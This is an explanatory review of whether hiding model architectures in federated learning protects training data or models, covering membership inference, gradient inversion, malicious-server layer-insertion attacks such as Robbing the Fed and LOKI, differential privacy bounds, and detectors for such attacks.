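# Private model architectures in collaborative learning and their effect on data leakage and model theft

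## Collaborative learning, model architectures and the three attacks

In collaborative learning, several parties jointly train their machine-learning models while each keeps its own data. Hospitals can build a better diagnostic model without exchanging patient records, and banks can do the same for fraud detection. The best-known form is federated learning, in which each party, or client, trains on its own data and sends the result to a server, which combines the clients' results. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google, which now uses the method in its Gboard phone keyboard.

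Even when clients keep their data local, an attacker can sometimes infer it from what they send, because what they send depends on the data. The model itself may also be worth stealing. For both reasons, some researchers want each party to hide its model's design, or architecture, as well as its data. Others think this adds little protection. The dispute is easy to confuse because most systems that hide a model's architecture also hide its learned parameters, which carry information about the training data.

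### Architecture and parameters

A model's architecture consists of its layers, their types and sizes, how they connect, and the rule each unit applies to its input. For example, McMahan and colleagues trained a network to recognize handwritten digits. It takes the 784 pixel values of a 28 by 28 image, passes them through two layers of 200 units each, and produces ten outputs, one per digit. Each unit in those two layers applies ReLU, which turns negative values into zero.

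The parameters of this design are its weights, one per connection, and its biases, one per unit. The first layer has 784 × 200 + 200 = 157,000 parameters, the second has 200 × 200 + 200 = 40,200, and the output layer has 200 × 10 + 10 = 2,010, for a total of 199,210. Training sets their values from the data, so two hospitals could use the same architecture and end up with entirely different parameters.

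An engineer usually chooses the architecture before training starts, so the architecture alone reveals almost nothing about any one patient. Hiding it can therefore protect the data only if knowing it would help an attacker learn more from something else, such as the model's outputs or a client's messages.

### One round of federated averaging

Federated averaging is the standard method. A typical round, as Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, goes like this:

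1. The server picks some clients.
2. Each of them downloads the current parameters w and a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data. For a small batch of records the program computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change every parameter so as to lower the model's error, and takes a small step that way. It then repeats this with further batches.
4. Each client sends back an update, meaning its changed parameters or the gradients.
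5. The server combines the updates into new parameters, and the next round begins.

The combining step is a weighted average:

w ← Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Here wₖ is the set of parameters that client k returns, nₖ is the number of records it holds, and n is the total number of records across the participating clients. Suppose one client has 600 records and returns 0.40 for the weight between the first pixel and the first unit, while another has 200 records and returns 0.80. The new weight is ¾ × 0.40 + ¼ × 0.80 = 0.50. The server averages the other 199,209 parameters in the same way.

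This only works if position 17 in one client's list is the same connection as position 17 in every other client's list. A client with 300 units in its first layer would return 235,200 weights for it, while the others, with 200 units, would return 156,800. The server would have nothing to match the extra weights with, and it could not tell which of the 300 units correspond to the other clients' 200. So all clients must use the same architecture.

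For averaging to work, the models also need to start from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained two copies of the digit network on separate sets of 600 images. Averaging the copies produced a bad model when they had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, the average did better on the full training set than either copy. This is why the server sends out the same starting parameters at the beginning of every round.

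In the standard method, participants can see the architecture because the training program contains it. Even without the program, they could infer the layer sizes from the sizes of the parameter arrays. When the clients are phones, Avent and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 10 million devices may take part in training a single model, and a design sent to that many strangers is hardly secret. Architecture secrecy makes more sense in what they call the cross-silo setting, where typically 2 to 100 organisations train together and some of them may be competitors. Avent and colleagues also sketch ways to conceal the model even from the clients that train it, using encryption or trusted execution environments (hardware that isolates code and data from the machine's owner), but both need substantial extra resources and typical systems use neither.

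### Who sees what

Parties that want different architectures have to exchange something other than the parameters of their main models. In prediction sharing, also called federated distillation, they exchange their models' outputs on a shared public dataset. In *FedMD* (2019), these outputs are logits, the raw scores a classifier gives each class before converting them to probabilities. In proxy sharing, the scheme in *Decentralized Federated Learning through Proxy Model Sharing* (2021), each party trains a second, usually smaller model with an agreed architecture and shares only that model.

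Split learning divides a single network between a client and a server. The client runs the layers up to a chosen cut and sends the resulting outputs to the server, which runs the remaining layers. To train the network, the server computes gradients from the final layer back to the cut and returns only the gradients at the cut, which the client uses to adjust its own layers. The raw data stay with the client, but the intermediate outputs can reveal a good deal about them. Avent and colleagues list formal privacy guarantees for split learning as an open problem.

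The table shows what each observer can learn about one client if everyone follows the protocol. An observer that follows the protocol but studies whatever it receives is called "honest-but-curious".

| Observer | Parameter sharing | Prediction sharing | Proxy sharing | Split learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Server | Architecture and the client's updates | The client's logits on public data | No server in the peer-to-peer version; otherwise the proxy model | Outputs at the cut, its own layers, and the labels unless the client keeps them |
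| Other clients | Architecture and the combined parameters | The combined logits | The proxy's architecture and parameters | Nothing in the simplest version, unless one of them runs the later layers |
| Eavesdropper on an open line | The shared model going out, the update coming back | Logits | The proxy's parameters | Outputs at the cut and the gradients sent back |
| Later user | Outputs of the shared model | Outputs of the client's own model, if offered | Outputs of the private model, if offered | Outputs of the two parts run together |

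Some entries depend on further choices. Encrypting the connection prevents the eavesdropper from reading the messages. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, lets the server learn only the sum of the updates, not the individual ones. A later user who receives the model on a device and breaks into the device gets the architecture and parameters, however the parties trained the model.

The server is usually the main privacy threat. As Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, it receives each client's model separately, while the clients see only the combined model and so have trouble linking what they learn from it to a particular client's data.

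### What the attackers want

In membership inference, the attacker has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. The attacker also needs access to the model's outputs, its parameters or the updates. Confirming membership can itself be damaging. Bai and colleagues note that if a model predicts cancer and was trained on patients, membership suggests that the person has cancer.

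In data reconstruction, the attacker starts without the record and tries to rebuild training inputs, such as an image or a line of text, from what a party shares. The attack is usually called gradient inversion when it works from a gradient or an update. CDEI's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), an explainer from a British government body, separates attacks on updates during training from attacks on the finished model. This distinction matters in practice because a protocol that perfectly conceals every update does not protect training data that the finished model has memorised.

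Model extraction targets the model rather than the data. The attacker typically queries the model and uses the answers to train a copy, called a surrogate model, or to recover parameters. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), also counts learning the architecture as model extraction. The architecture may therefore be something the attacker uses or something the attacker steals, and a finding about one case may not apply to the other. NIST adds that extraction is often a step towards further attacks, since an attacker who has copied the model can study it at leisure.

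### How to score a membership attack

Many papers report a membership attack's accuracy, the share of correct answers when half the records are members, so that guessing scores 50%. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued against this measure in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. An attack that is always right about one user in a thousand and guesses at random for the rest has an accuracy of 50.05%. So does an attack that is right with probability 50.05% about every user. Yet only the first reveals any user's membership with certainty.

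A recommended measure of a membership inference attack is its true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it mistakes for members. For example, a false-positive rate of 0.1% allows 25 errors among 25,000 non-members, and the attack is measured by the share of members it identifies within that limit. Random guessing would identify 0.1% of them.

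The two measures can give very different results. Carlini and colleagues tried a simple attack that calls a record a member if the model's error on it (its loss) is low. Against a standard image classifier, the attack was 60% accurate, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it identified no members. Its accuracy came from correctly classifying records with very high loss as non-members. The stricter measure was still usual in 2025, according to *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025), but much of the older evidence on federated learning is reported as plain accuracy and may overstate what an attacker could do to any particular person.

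### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what a training procedure releases. A randomised procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set S of possible results,

Pr(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Adding or removing one record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. Smaller values of ε and δ mean more privacy. Avent and colleagues explain that in federated learning, D and D′ usually differ in all of one client's records, which gives a stronger guarantee. To provide it, the server limits the size of each update and adds random noise to the sum of the updates, which often reduces accuracy somewhat.

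The definition translates directly into the error rates above. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) gives the relation between false alarms and missed detections, and rearranging it yields

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can identify more than about 0.27% of members. This bound doesn't depend on what the attacker knows, so it holds even against someone who has the full architecture. It becomes uninformative when ε is large. At ε = 8 it already exceeds 100%, and NIST notes that the 2020 US census used 19.61. Actual leakage may be far below the bound, but the formula doesn't establish that. Differential privacy also gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the training records and not the model.

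### Four levels of knowledge

How much an attacker knows about the target comes in steps:

1. **Outputs only.** The attacker can query the model and see its answers.
2. **Outputs and architecture.** The attacker also knows the design, but none of the learned numbers.
3. **Architecture and parameters.** The attacker has the whole finished model and can run it privately.
4. **Architecture, parameters and updates.** The attacker has also watched the model change during training.

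The effect of keeping an architecture secret can be measured by comparing an attacker who sees only the model's outputs with one who also knows its architecture, with everything else held equal. Few papers make this comparison. Attacks are usually called black-box if the attacker sees only outputs and white-box if the attacker knows both the architecture and the parameters. *LeakBoost* (2026) and *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) still divide membership attacks this way. NIST classes an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters as "gray-box", a term that also covers other kinds of partial knowledge.

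*Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) reports membership inference attacks on DenseNet, then a leading image classifier. An attack that used only the model's outputs was 54.5% accurate, barely better than chance. With access to the architecture and parameters, accuracy rose to 74.3%. In federated training, a client that only observed the combined updates reached 72.2% accuracy, and the server, which saw each client's update, reached 79.2%.

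The stronger attack uses the gradient of the target model's loss on the suspect record with respect to every parameter, which can't be computed without the parameters. An attacker who knew only that the target was a DenseNet and how many layers it had could not have run this attack. The jump from 54.5% to 74.3% therefore doesn't show how much knowing the architecture alone would help an attacker.

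Theoretical work has also mostly not separated the effect of knowing the architecture from that of knowing the parameters. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) concluded in *White-box vs Black-box* that the best possible membership attack depends only on the loss, so outputs are as useful to the attacker as parameters. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) showed in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* that the best attack does need the parameters when models are trained by stochastic gradient descent, the usual batch-by-batch method. If the earlier result had held, knowing the architecture alone could not have helped an ideal attacker who already had the outputs, because even the architecture and parameters together would have added nothing.

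Real attackers have to estimate what the target model's outputs would look like with and without the suspect record in its training data. They commonly do this by training shadow models, which are stand-ins whose training data the attacker controls. It is natural to give shadow models the same architecture as the target, which is one plausible way that knowing the architecture could help an attacker even when the parameters stay hidden. A fair test would be to attack the same target twice using the same outputs, once with shadow models of the right architecture and once with shadow models of a wrong one.

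## The case for keeping architectures private

Most researchers who argue for keeping architectures private build collaborative-learning systems, and they usually make the argument in a sentence or two before describing their method. They mix three reasons, any of which could be true without the others. A design may be a trade secret, an attacker who knows the design can imitate the model more closely, and an attacker may not be able to use one method on all clients if each uses a different design.

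### The design as a trade secret

In federated averaging, a company has to show its architecture to every other participant, including any competitors. Ye, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, survey systems whose clients differ in data, hardware or models. They note that clients are often reluctant to reveal their designs because they want to protect their "commercial proprietary information and privacy". Their example is a group of healthcare institutions that design different models for different tasks but still want to learn from each other.

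In *Completely Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2022) treat a client's architecture as private information, just like the kinds of measurement it collects and how common each class is in its data (which might show, for instance, what customers a company is after). In their view, clients currently have to either stay out of federated learning or compromise on privacy and performance. If that's right, clients that can't keep their architectures secret would often not collaborate at all, which would be a loss even if secrecy did nothing to stop attackers.

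Their own method keeps most of the design hidden. Clients share only the head, the last layer, which turns the model's internal description of an input into class scores. In ResNet-18, a common image classifier, the head has 0.51 million of the 11.69 million parameters. The clients must agree on the size of the head, but each can design the rest of its model freely.

In *Bridging Model Heterogeneity in Federated Learning via Uncertainty-based Asymmetrical Reciprocity Learning*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) warn that uploading a model's full structure and parameters creates security risks and privacy concerns, "particularly for business corporations" and organisations in sensitive fields. Their system, FedType, uses a small proxy model instead. They don't distinguish the risks of sharing the structure from those of sharing the parameters, and a company worried about rivals might not either,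 since a rival could use either one.

This argument holds even without a successful attack on the training data, but only if the design is worth hiding. In their image experiments, Liu and colleagues gave the clients MobileNet-V3, ResNet-18 and VGG, which are all public designs. That is normal for a research paper, and a company's own design might be much more distinctive, but we can't tell from these experiments how often real clients have a design worth protecting.

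### Attacks that imitate the target

Shadow models and surrogate models are both imitations of the target. If the target is a deep network and the imitation is a shallow one, the two may memorise different records and make different mistakes, so what the attacker learns from the imitation may not apply to the target.

Gradient inversion seems to depend even more on knowing the architecture. A typical attacker starts with a random image, computes the gradient it would produce in the client's model, and adjusts the image until its gradient matches the one the client sent. The attacker needs to know how the parameters fit together to compute this gradient, and researchers at NVIDIA have advised withholding the architecture from the server.

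*FLARE* (2025) makes a recent version of the argument. It describes how an eavesdropper can use patterns in a client's wireless traffic to tell whether the client is training a convolutional network, commonly used for images, or a recurrent one, built for sequences. According to the paper, an eavesdropper who knows this can build surrogates of the right type and choose inversion and membership attacks to suit, and these work better than generic black-box attacks. The paper presents this as an implication of its result on identifying architectures from traffic.

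A client's architecture can also leak information more directly. Certain architectures go with certain kinds of data, so the architecture hints at what the client holds. This leak is much smaller than the others, because learning that a hospital trains on images, for example, doesn't tell an attacker whose images they are.

### Different designs for different clients

When all clients use the same model, a malicious client can develop an attack on its own copy and expect it to work on everyone else's. If ten hospitals use ten different architectures, the attacker may have to develop ten attacks. *Decentralized Federated Learning through Proxy Model Sharing*, which presents the ProxyFL method, states more cautiously that letting clients choose their architectures independently "may enhance security" against attackers who know the architecture.

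Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023) write in *UNIDEAL* that using different architectures further reduces the chance that someone will reverse-engineer the clients' data, a common problem when clients share all their parameters. But clients in UNIDEAL share only the head, which is about 2% of the model by size in the ResNet-18 experiments. If the data are harder to reverse-engineer, that could be because clients don't share the rest of the model, and this explanation would hold even if every client used the same published design. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy, communication and running time, but did not test any attacks. Mixing architectures raised accuracy on handwritten digits from 94.9% to 95.4%, though the clients in that test used the designs that had performed best locally.

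Ye and colleagues write that heterogeneity, including differences in model design, will "inevitably exacerbate privacy leakage", although they also list robustness among the benefits of heterogeneous federated learning. Their survey therefore supports the trade-secret argument much better than it supports this one.

Architectures can also be diverse without being secret. Ten hospitals could publish ten different designs, and an attacker would still have to deal with all ten. Choosing its own design does not always protect a client, either. *Privacy and Accuracy Implications of Model Complexity and Integration* (2023) describes it as known that more complex models are more vulnerable to membership inference, so a hospital that picks a bigger model may leak more about its patients, whether or not it hides the design.

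### Tracing the ProxyFL citations

The ProxyFL paper states the case for secrecy most explicitly. It says that revealing a model's structure can expose proprietary information, increase the risk of adversarial attacks, and "leak private information about the local datasets". The same sentence appears in the version published in *Nature Communications* in 2023. The paper cites no source for the first claim, one earlier work for each of the other two, and a third work for the benefit of independent architectures.

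In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) studied adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker alters slightly so that a model misclassifies them, and broke a well-known defence called defensive distillation. Their work doesn't concern training data leakage, and it gives little support to the idea that varied architectures protect against attack. They recommend that anyone proposing a defence show that adversarial examples built on an unsecured model fail to transfer to the secured one. Attacks can sometimes transfer between models, so a different architecture can't be assumed to offer protection without testing.

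*Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning as a Service* (Truex, Liu and colleagues, 2018) is cited to support the claim that keeping architectures private reduces the leakage of local data. The paper did study leakage, but it reported that using the target's type of model in the attack "may not increase attack effectiveness".

The ProxyFL paper contains no attack. It states that it deals with privacy and not security, and that it assumes all clients act in good faith. In both of its medical experiments, the private and proxy models had the same architecture (VGG in one, ResNet-18 in the other), so anyone who received a proxy would have known the private design too.

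The formal privacy guarantee comes from training the proxy with differential privacy. For the four institutions in the cancer experiment, ε was between 2.08 and 2.36, treating each image patch as a separate patient. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack on a proxy could therefore identify more than about 1.1% of the patches used to train it, even if the attacker knew every architecture involved. To keep the private model accurate, clients train it without added noise, so it has no such guarantee. Its safety depends entirely on keeping outsiders from accessing it, especially its parameters and outputs.

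### Fredrikson and colleagues on decision trees

The citation for attack risk is the most relevant of the three. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) compares white-box and black-box attackers in model inversion, where an attacker uses a model to work out something private about a person, such as a missing survey answer.

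Their first targets were decision trees, which make a prediction by checking a series of conditions and following a different branch for each result. Fredrikson and colleagues took two trees from BigML, an online service that let owners publish a tree either for queries only or for download. One was built from a survey about how Americans like their steak, which included a question about whether respondents had ever cheated on a partner. The other was built from part of the General Social Survey (GSS), a large study of US residents, and the sensitive question was whether respondents had watched an X-rated film in the past year. The tests covered 332 people from the first survey and 16,127 from the second.

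The attacker wanted to infer one sensitive answer a person had given and already knew most of the others. In the black-box attack, they tried each possible value for the sensitive answer, looked at the decision tree's prediction, and chose the value that best fitted the known outcome and the overall frequency of each answer. The white-box attacker could also see the tree itself and how many training records had followed each path.

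| Survey | Attacker | Share of "yes" guesses that were right | Share of true "yes" answers found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steak | Black-box | 85.7% | 21.1% |
| Steak | White-box | 100% | 21.1% |
| GSS | Black-box | 38.8% | 1.0% |
| GSS | White-box | 100% | 0.7% |

In the steak survey, these percentages fit 12 people found out of 57 who had admitted to cheating. Both attackers found 12, and the black-box attacker also wrongly accused two others. In the GSS, the white-box attacker found only about 20 people out of roughly 3,000, but made no false accusations, whereas most of the black-box attacker's accusations were false. (The accuracy figures for the GSS are puzzling. An attacker who never wrongly guesses "yes" should be at least as accurate as one who always guesses "no", but the paper gives 80.3% for the former and 82.0% for the latter.)

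White-box access clearly made the accusations more reliable, but it gave the attacker much more than an architecture. It included the path counts, which are statistics about the training data, and Fredrikson and colleagues attribute the improvement to these counts. Even without them, a decision tree's architecture is hard to separate from its parameters, because the training algorithm uses the data to choose the tree's questions. Downloading a tree is therefore closer to getting a neural network's parameters than to getting its design.

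Changing the steak tree's design also protected it, without any need to keep the design secret. With the sensitive question at the top, the white-box attack was only 1% more accurate than always guessing "no", and the tree made its best predictions.

### Fredrikson and colleagues on faces

The second set of targets was face-recognition models trained on photographs of 40 people. Given a person's name, the attacker started from a blank image and repeatedly changed its pixels to make the model more confident that the image showed that person. Online workers then saw the result next to five photographs and had to pick the right person or say that none matched. With the simplest model, which had no hidden layers, workers were right 75% of the time overall, and up to 87% of the time when the person was among the photographs. They did worse with the two deeper networks.

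A white-box attacker can use the architecture and parameters to compute the best direction in which to change an image, while a black-box attacker has to estimate it by nudging each of the roughly 10,000 pixels and querying the model. This made little difference for the simplest model, where the images looked identical and took about a minute instead of 1.4 seconds. For the deeper networks, the white-box attack took roughly 11 to 22 minutes, while Fredrikson and colleagues estimated that the black-box version would take 50 to 80 days. These attacks needed thousands of steps, and each black-box step would take around 24 minutes, at about 20,000 queries per step and 70 milliseconds per query.

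This result and their test of a simple defence are both good evidence for not handing over a model. When the simplest model rounded its confidence scores to the nearest 0.05, the black-box attack no longer produced a recognisable face. They saw no obvious way to get the same effect against a white-box attacker while keeping the model useful.

But none of the attackers tested knew the architecture without also knowing the parameters. An attacker with only the architecture couldn't have computed the gradients directly, and would have had to send the same slow queries or train a copy first. The attack on one of the deeper networks did exploit its structure. It searched among the internal codes of the first layer and cleaned up the image at each step, which gave clearer faces, but it also required that layer's learned parameters.

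### What the three arguments rest on

The trade-secret argument rests on commercial preference. A company is entitled to keep its design from competitors without proving that this protects anyone's data, but it shouldn't present that preference as a privacy measure.

The measurements closest to the argument from imitation compare access to a model's outputs with full access to the model. The ProxyFL paper calls an attack white-box if the attacker knows the architecture, and it cites Fredrikson and colleagues without noting that their white-box attacker can download the entire model. The argument for hiding the architecture alone rests on reasoning. That reasoning is strongest for gradient inversion, where the attacker has to run the client's network, and weaker for membership inference, where the finding by Truex and colleagues is evidence against it.

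The argument from diversity rests on reasoning alone. Testing it would mean attacking two groups of clients that share the same amount of information, one with mixed model designs and one with a single design. Neither the paper by Yang and colleagues nor the ProxyFL paper includes such a test.

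## The case against relying on secrecy

People who doubt the value of private architectures make two independent objections. One is that secrecy adds little, because a good defence should work even against an attacker who knows the design. The other is that secrecy can do harm, because clients that can't see the model they train can't check whether someone built it to leak their data.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

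The first objection comes from cryptography. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. One was that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it could safely fall into enemy hands. Another was that users could change the key at will. Cryptographers now usually state a single rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key.

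The rule has a practical basis. Many people handle a cipher machine, so an enemy will probably get hold of one eventually, and replacing all the machines takes years, whereas a key can be replaced in moments. An architecture is much more like the machine than the key. In federated averaging every client has a copy, and replacing it means finding another design that works as well, training it from the start and getting all the clients to switch together. A protocol whose privacy depends on a secret architecture may therefore not recover from a single leak.

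The comparison is weaker in other respects. A good cipher stays secure when its design becomes public because its security depends only on the key, and a neural network has no obvious equivalent of a key. Hiding the parameters isn't enough, since the model's outputs and updates depend on them and carry information about the training data. Without a key, even a weak extra obstacle might be worth having. Kerckhoffs was also trying to protect messages, not the cipher. If a company considers its architecture a trade secret, the design itself needs protection, and the principle gives no reason to publish it.

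### Designs that are easy to guess

Tsiolakis, Perifanis and colleagues (2025) apply the principle to membership inference in *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks*. They ask whether machine unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen records from a trained model without retraining it from scratch, also hides those records from an attacker. Their attacker trains five shadow models with the same architecture as the target.

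Researchers who assume that the attacker knows the model's architecture justify this partly by saying that many organisations use standard architectures, such as ResNet or VGG, which an informed attacker can easily guess. They also argue that security should depend on the secrecy of data or keys, not of the algorithm, so a test should assume this worst case. The assumption also makes the results easier to interpret, because if the attack fails, the cause can't be that the shadow models had the wrong architecture (though they note that attacks have worked despite such a mismatch).

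An architecture can be much easier to guess than a cryptographic key. An attacker who has narrowed the target down to 1,000 equally likely designs is missing about 10 bits of information, while a modern cipher key has 128 or more. But this applies mostly to clients that use well-known designs. A company's own unusual design is harder to guess, and companies with such designs also have the most to lose by revealing them.

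Tsiolakis and colleagues write that matching the shadow models to the target makes the attack more effective than a strictly black-box one, but they didn't measure the difference by repeating the attack with the wrong architecture. Their study therefore doesn't show that the architecture is useless to an attacker. Assuming the worst case makes sense when testing a defence, but a hospital deciding whether to publish its design wants to know how much worse a real attacker would do without it.

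They also say their worst case gives a more robust upper bound on the privacy risk. Strictly speaking, an attack can only establish a lower bound, because an upper bound has to cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

### A limit that covers every attacker

Differential privacy provides such a bound. Suppose an attacker looks at what the training procedure released and says whether Ann's record is a "member" or "non-member" of the training data. The chance that training produces a release that makes the attacker say "member" is the true-positive rate if Ann's record is in the data, and the false-positive rate if it isn't. Differential privacy limits membership attacks by limiting how far the first rate can exceed the second.

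Knowing the architecture may help the attacker choose a better S, but the bound stays the same because the definition covers every possible S. The bound also stays the same if the attacker has unlimited computing power or already knows every record except Ann's.

With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker can expect to identify at most 2.718 × 0.001 + 0.00001, or about 0.27%, of members. Given 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members, an attacker who mislabels 25 non-members as members can expect to find at most 68 members, compared with 25 by random guessing. Hiding the architecture might push the actual number further below 68, but the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the architecture.

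The actual random numbers used as noise must stay secret, but everyone can know how much noise the procedure adds. These numbers are probably the closest equivalent here to the key in Kerckhoffs's principle.

Publishing a model's full architecture leaves the ε of its differential privacy guarantee unchanged, as long as the designer chose the architecture without looking at the training data. The guarantee doesn't cover the architecture itself, so it doesn't help a company that wants to keep its design secret.

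It also matters who adds the noise. Suliman, Leith and Halimi point out in *Re-evaluating the Privacy Benefit of Federated Learning* that clients can add it themselves, but each must then add so much that the model performs worse. Spreading the noise over many clients solves this only if the clients are real, and the server chooses who takes part. A malicious server could group one real client with fake devices that add no noise. The privacy guarantee would then hold only with a much larger ε than the client expected.

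### Why participants may want to see the design

The second objection concerns trust in the server, which supplies the model in ordinary federated learning. Suliman and colleagues list what a client must take on trust, including that nobody designed the model to make user data recoverable. They ask what federated learning adds if clients must trust the server this much, since they could equally trust it to train on their raw data in memory and then delete that data.

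The next-word model in Google's Gboard keyboard shows that a design can leak data even when its designers mean no harm. The model's last layer gives a score to each of 9,502 words and has one bias per word. The gradient for a word's bias is the sum of the probabilities the model gave that word at each position, minus one for each time the user typed it. Suppose the model gave "hospital" a probability of 2% at each of ten positions. The gradient is then 0.2 if the user never typed the word and −0.8 if the user typed it once. A negative gradient therefore reveals that the user typed the word.

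Suliman and colleagues simulated this attack with clients that each trained on 64 sentences from Stack Exchange. Without the final bias, the attack became less effective as secure aggregation combined the updates of more clients. With the bias, aggregation seemed to give no extra protection. An expert who could see the architecture might notice the problem and remove the bias. Most phone users could not, so they would have to rely on outside experts, who could inspect the design only if it were published.

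### How an inserted layer separates the inputs

A malicious server can do much more damage by choosing a design that leaks. *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) describes one such attack, which uses a fully connected layer. Every unit in this layer multiplies the whole input by its weights and adds a bias. For a single input x, the gradient for a unit's weights is g · x and the gradient for its bias is g, where g is a number that measures how the unit's output affects the error. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers x exactly.

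When a client trains on a batch, it combines the gradients of all the records, so the same division gives only a blend of the records. Fowl and colleagues found a way to undo the blending by adding a layer at the front of the network. All the layer's units have the same weights, which measure something simple like an image's average brightness. Their biases differ, so each unit switches on only when the brightness exceeds its own threshold. An image that doesn't switch a unit on adds nothing to that unit's gradients.

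Suppose a batch has three images, A, B and C, with brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and that their values of g are a, b and c:

| Unit | Threshold | Weight gradient | Bias gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | aA + bB + cC | a + b + c |
| 2 | 0.4 | bB + cC | b + c |
| 3 | 0.6 | cC | c |

Subtracting the second row from the first leaves aA and a, and dividing aA by a gives image A. Rows two and three give B in the same way, and the last row gives C directly. This works only if each image has the same g at every unit it switches on. The server can ensure this by giving all the units identical connections to the next layer. If two images fall between the same pair of thresholds, the server gets a blend of them. It therefore needs many units, and a rough idea of how brightness varies in the clients' data to space the thresholds well.

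Fowl and colleagues added 128 such units to a ResNet-18 and recovered most of a batch of 64 photographs almost perfectly. In another version, the server targets only one image per batch, using two units that add about 1% to the model's parameters. From a gradient averaged over 16,384 images, they recovered an exact copy of a photograph of a minibus with a readable licence plate. Large batches and secure aggregation had seemed to offer good protection because earlier attacks worked badly when many records contributed to an update.

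*LOKI* (Zhao, Sharma et al., 2023) extends the attack to many clients at once. The server puts a convolutional layer in front of the inserted one and sends each client a different version of this convolutional layer. Each version passes the image along its own set of channels and outputs zeros on the others. The weight gradients from different clients therefore sit in different places and don't mix when secure aggregation adds up the updates. The server can then recover the images and tell which client each one came from.

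Zhao and colleagues recovered 5,290 of 6,400 images (83%) in one round from 100 clients holding 64 images each. The images came from CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs. On handwritten digits, they recovered 77%. The best earlier method recovered about 50 images on each dataset. They counted an image as recovered if it came out separate from the others and reasonably similar to the original, so not all of the recovered images are perfect copies.

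The attack on a single client failed only when the added noise was large enough that it would also ruin the model's accuracy. Clients would also have to add noise in every round, because they don't know when the server will attack.

### What inspection can catch

These attacks depend on clients running whatever model they receive. By the figures in the LOKI paper, attacking 100 clients adds about 80 million parameters, while the ResNet-50 in the experiments has around 25 million. Most of the added parameters are zeros, which would compress well, but a client that knew the intended architecture would very likely notice them. Zhao and colleagues reply that phones may lack the computing power for a thorough check, and that the server could use layers deeper in the network, where they look less out of place.

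*On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) considers inserted layers easy to detect because participants agree on the architecture in advance. *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) argues that an attack using such layers can fail even if the client doesn't look for it. When a client loads parameters into its own definition of the model, common software either reports an error or ignores any layer that the definition lacks.

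That protection depends on the client having its own definition of the model. If the server sends a program that defines the model, as in the standard method, it can include the extra layer in that program. A malicious program might not need an extra layer. *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* (2024) presents a reconstruction attack that poisons the training code, so participants would have to inspect the code as well as the architecture.

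Approving the architecture once is not enough either. If a model already begins with a large fully connected layer, as many models for tabular data do, the server can run the attack of Fowl and colleagues by changing only the parameters. The layer can behave normally for many rounds before the server sends the malicious values.

More recent attacks deliberately leave the architecture unchanged. In *ARES*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume that clients would notice or reject an unexpected change of design. Their server instead changes the parameters so that an existing fully connected layer reveals its inputs, then reconstructs the original images from those inputs. In *No More Guessing*, Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) recover exact rows of tabular data and can confirm that a recovered row is correct. They assume that clients don't check the parameters they receive.

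Clients could check the models they receive for signs of an attack. Carletti and colleagues built a detector that looks for layers whose units all compute nearly the same thing, which rarely happens in normal training. It also compares the new model with the client's last trusted copy, checking for sudden jumps in the loss or a collapse in gradient size. They tested it on four attacks that change only parameters, in 22 combinations of attack, dataset, model and number of clients, and it caught every attack. In 19 of the combinations it raised false alarms in fewer than 1% of honest rounds, but in the worst case it did so in 34%. With more cautious settings, that rate fell to about 4% and the detector still caught nearly all the attacks.

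The detector would probably catch ARES too, since Gong and colleagues give all the units in one layer identical weights. This fits Wang and Li's view that an attack can't both recover a lot of data and stay hidden, and that such attacks are not a serious threat in practice. However, Carletti and colleagues tested the attacks as published. Fowl and colleagues had already suggested hiding the malicious units among random ones, which would make the layer look more varied. An attacker who knows how the detector works might do better than the attacks tested.

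Other detectors make more mistakes. *Nosy Layers, Noisy Fixes* (Nandi, Batista and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that looks for layers that learn a lot but contribute little to the model's output. Against LOKI, the method had a true-positive rate of 91% and a true-negative rate of 89%.

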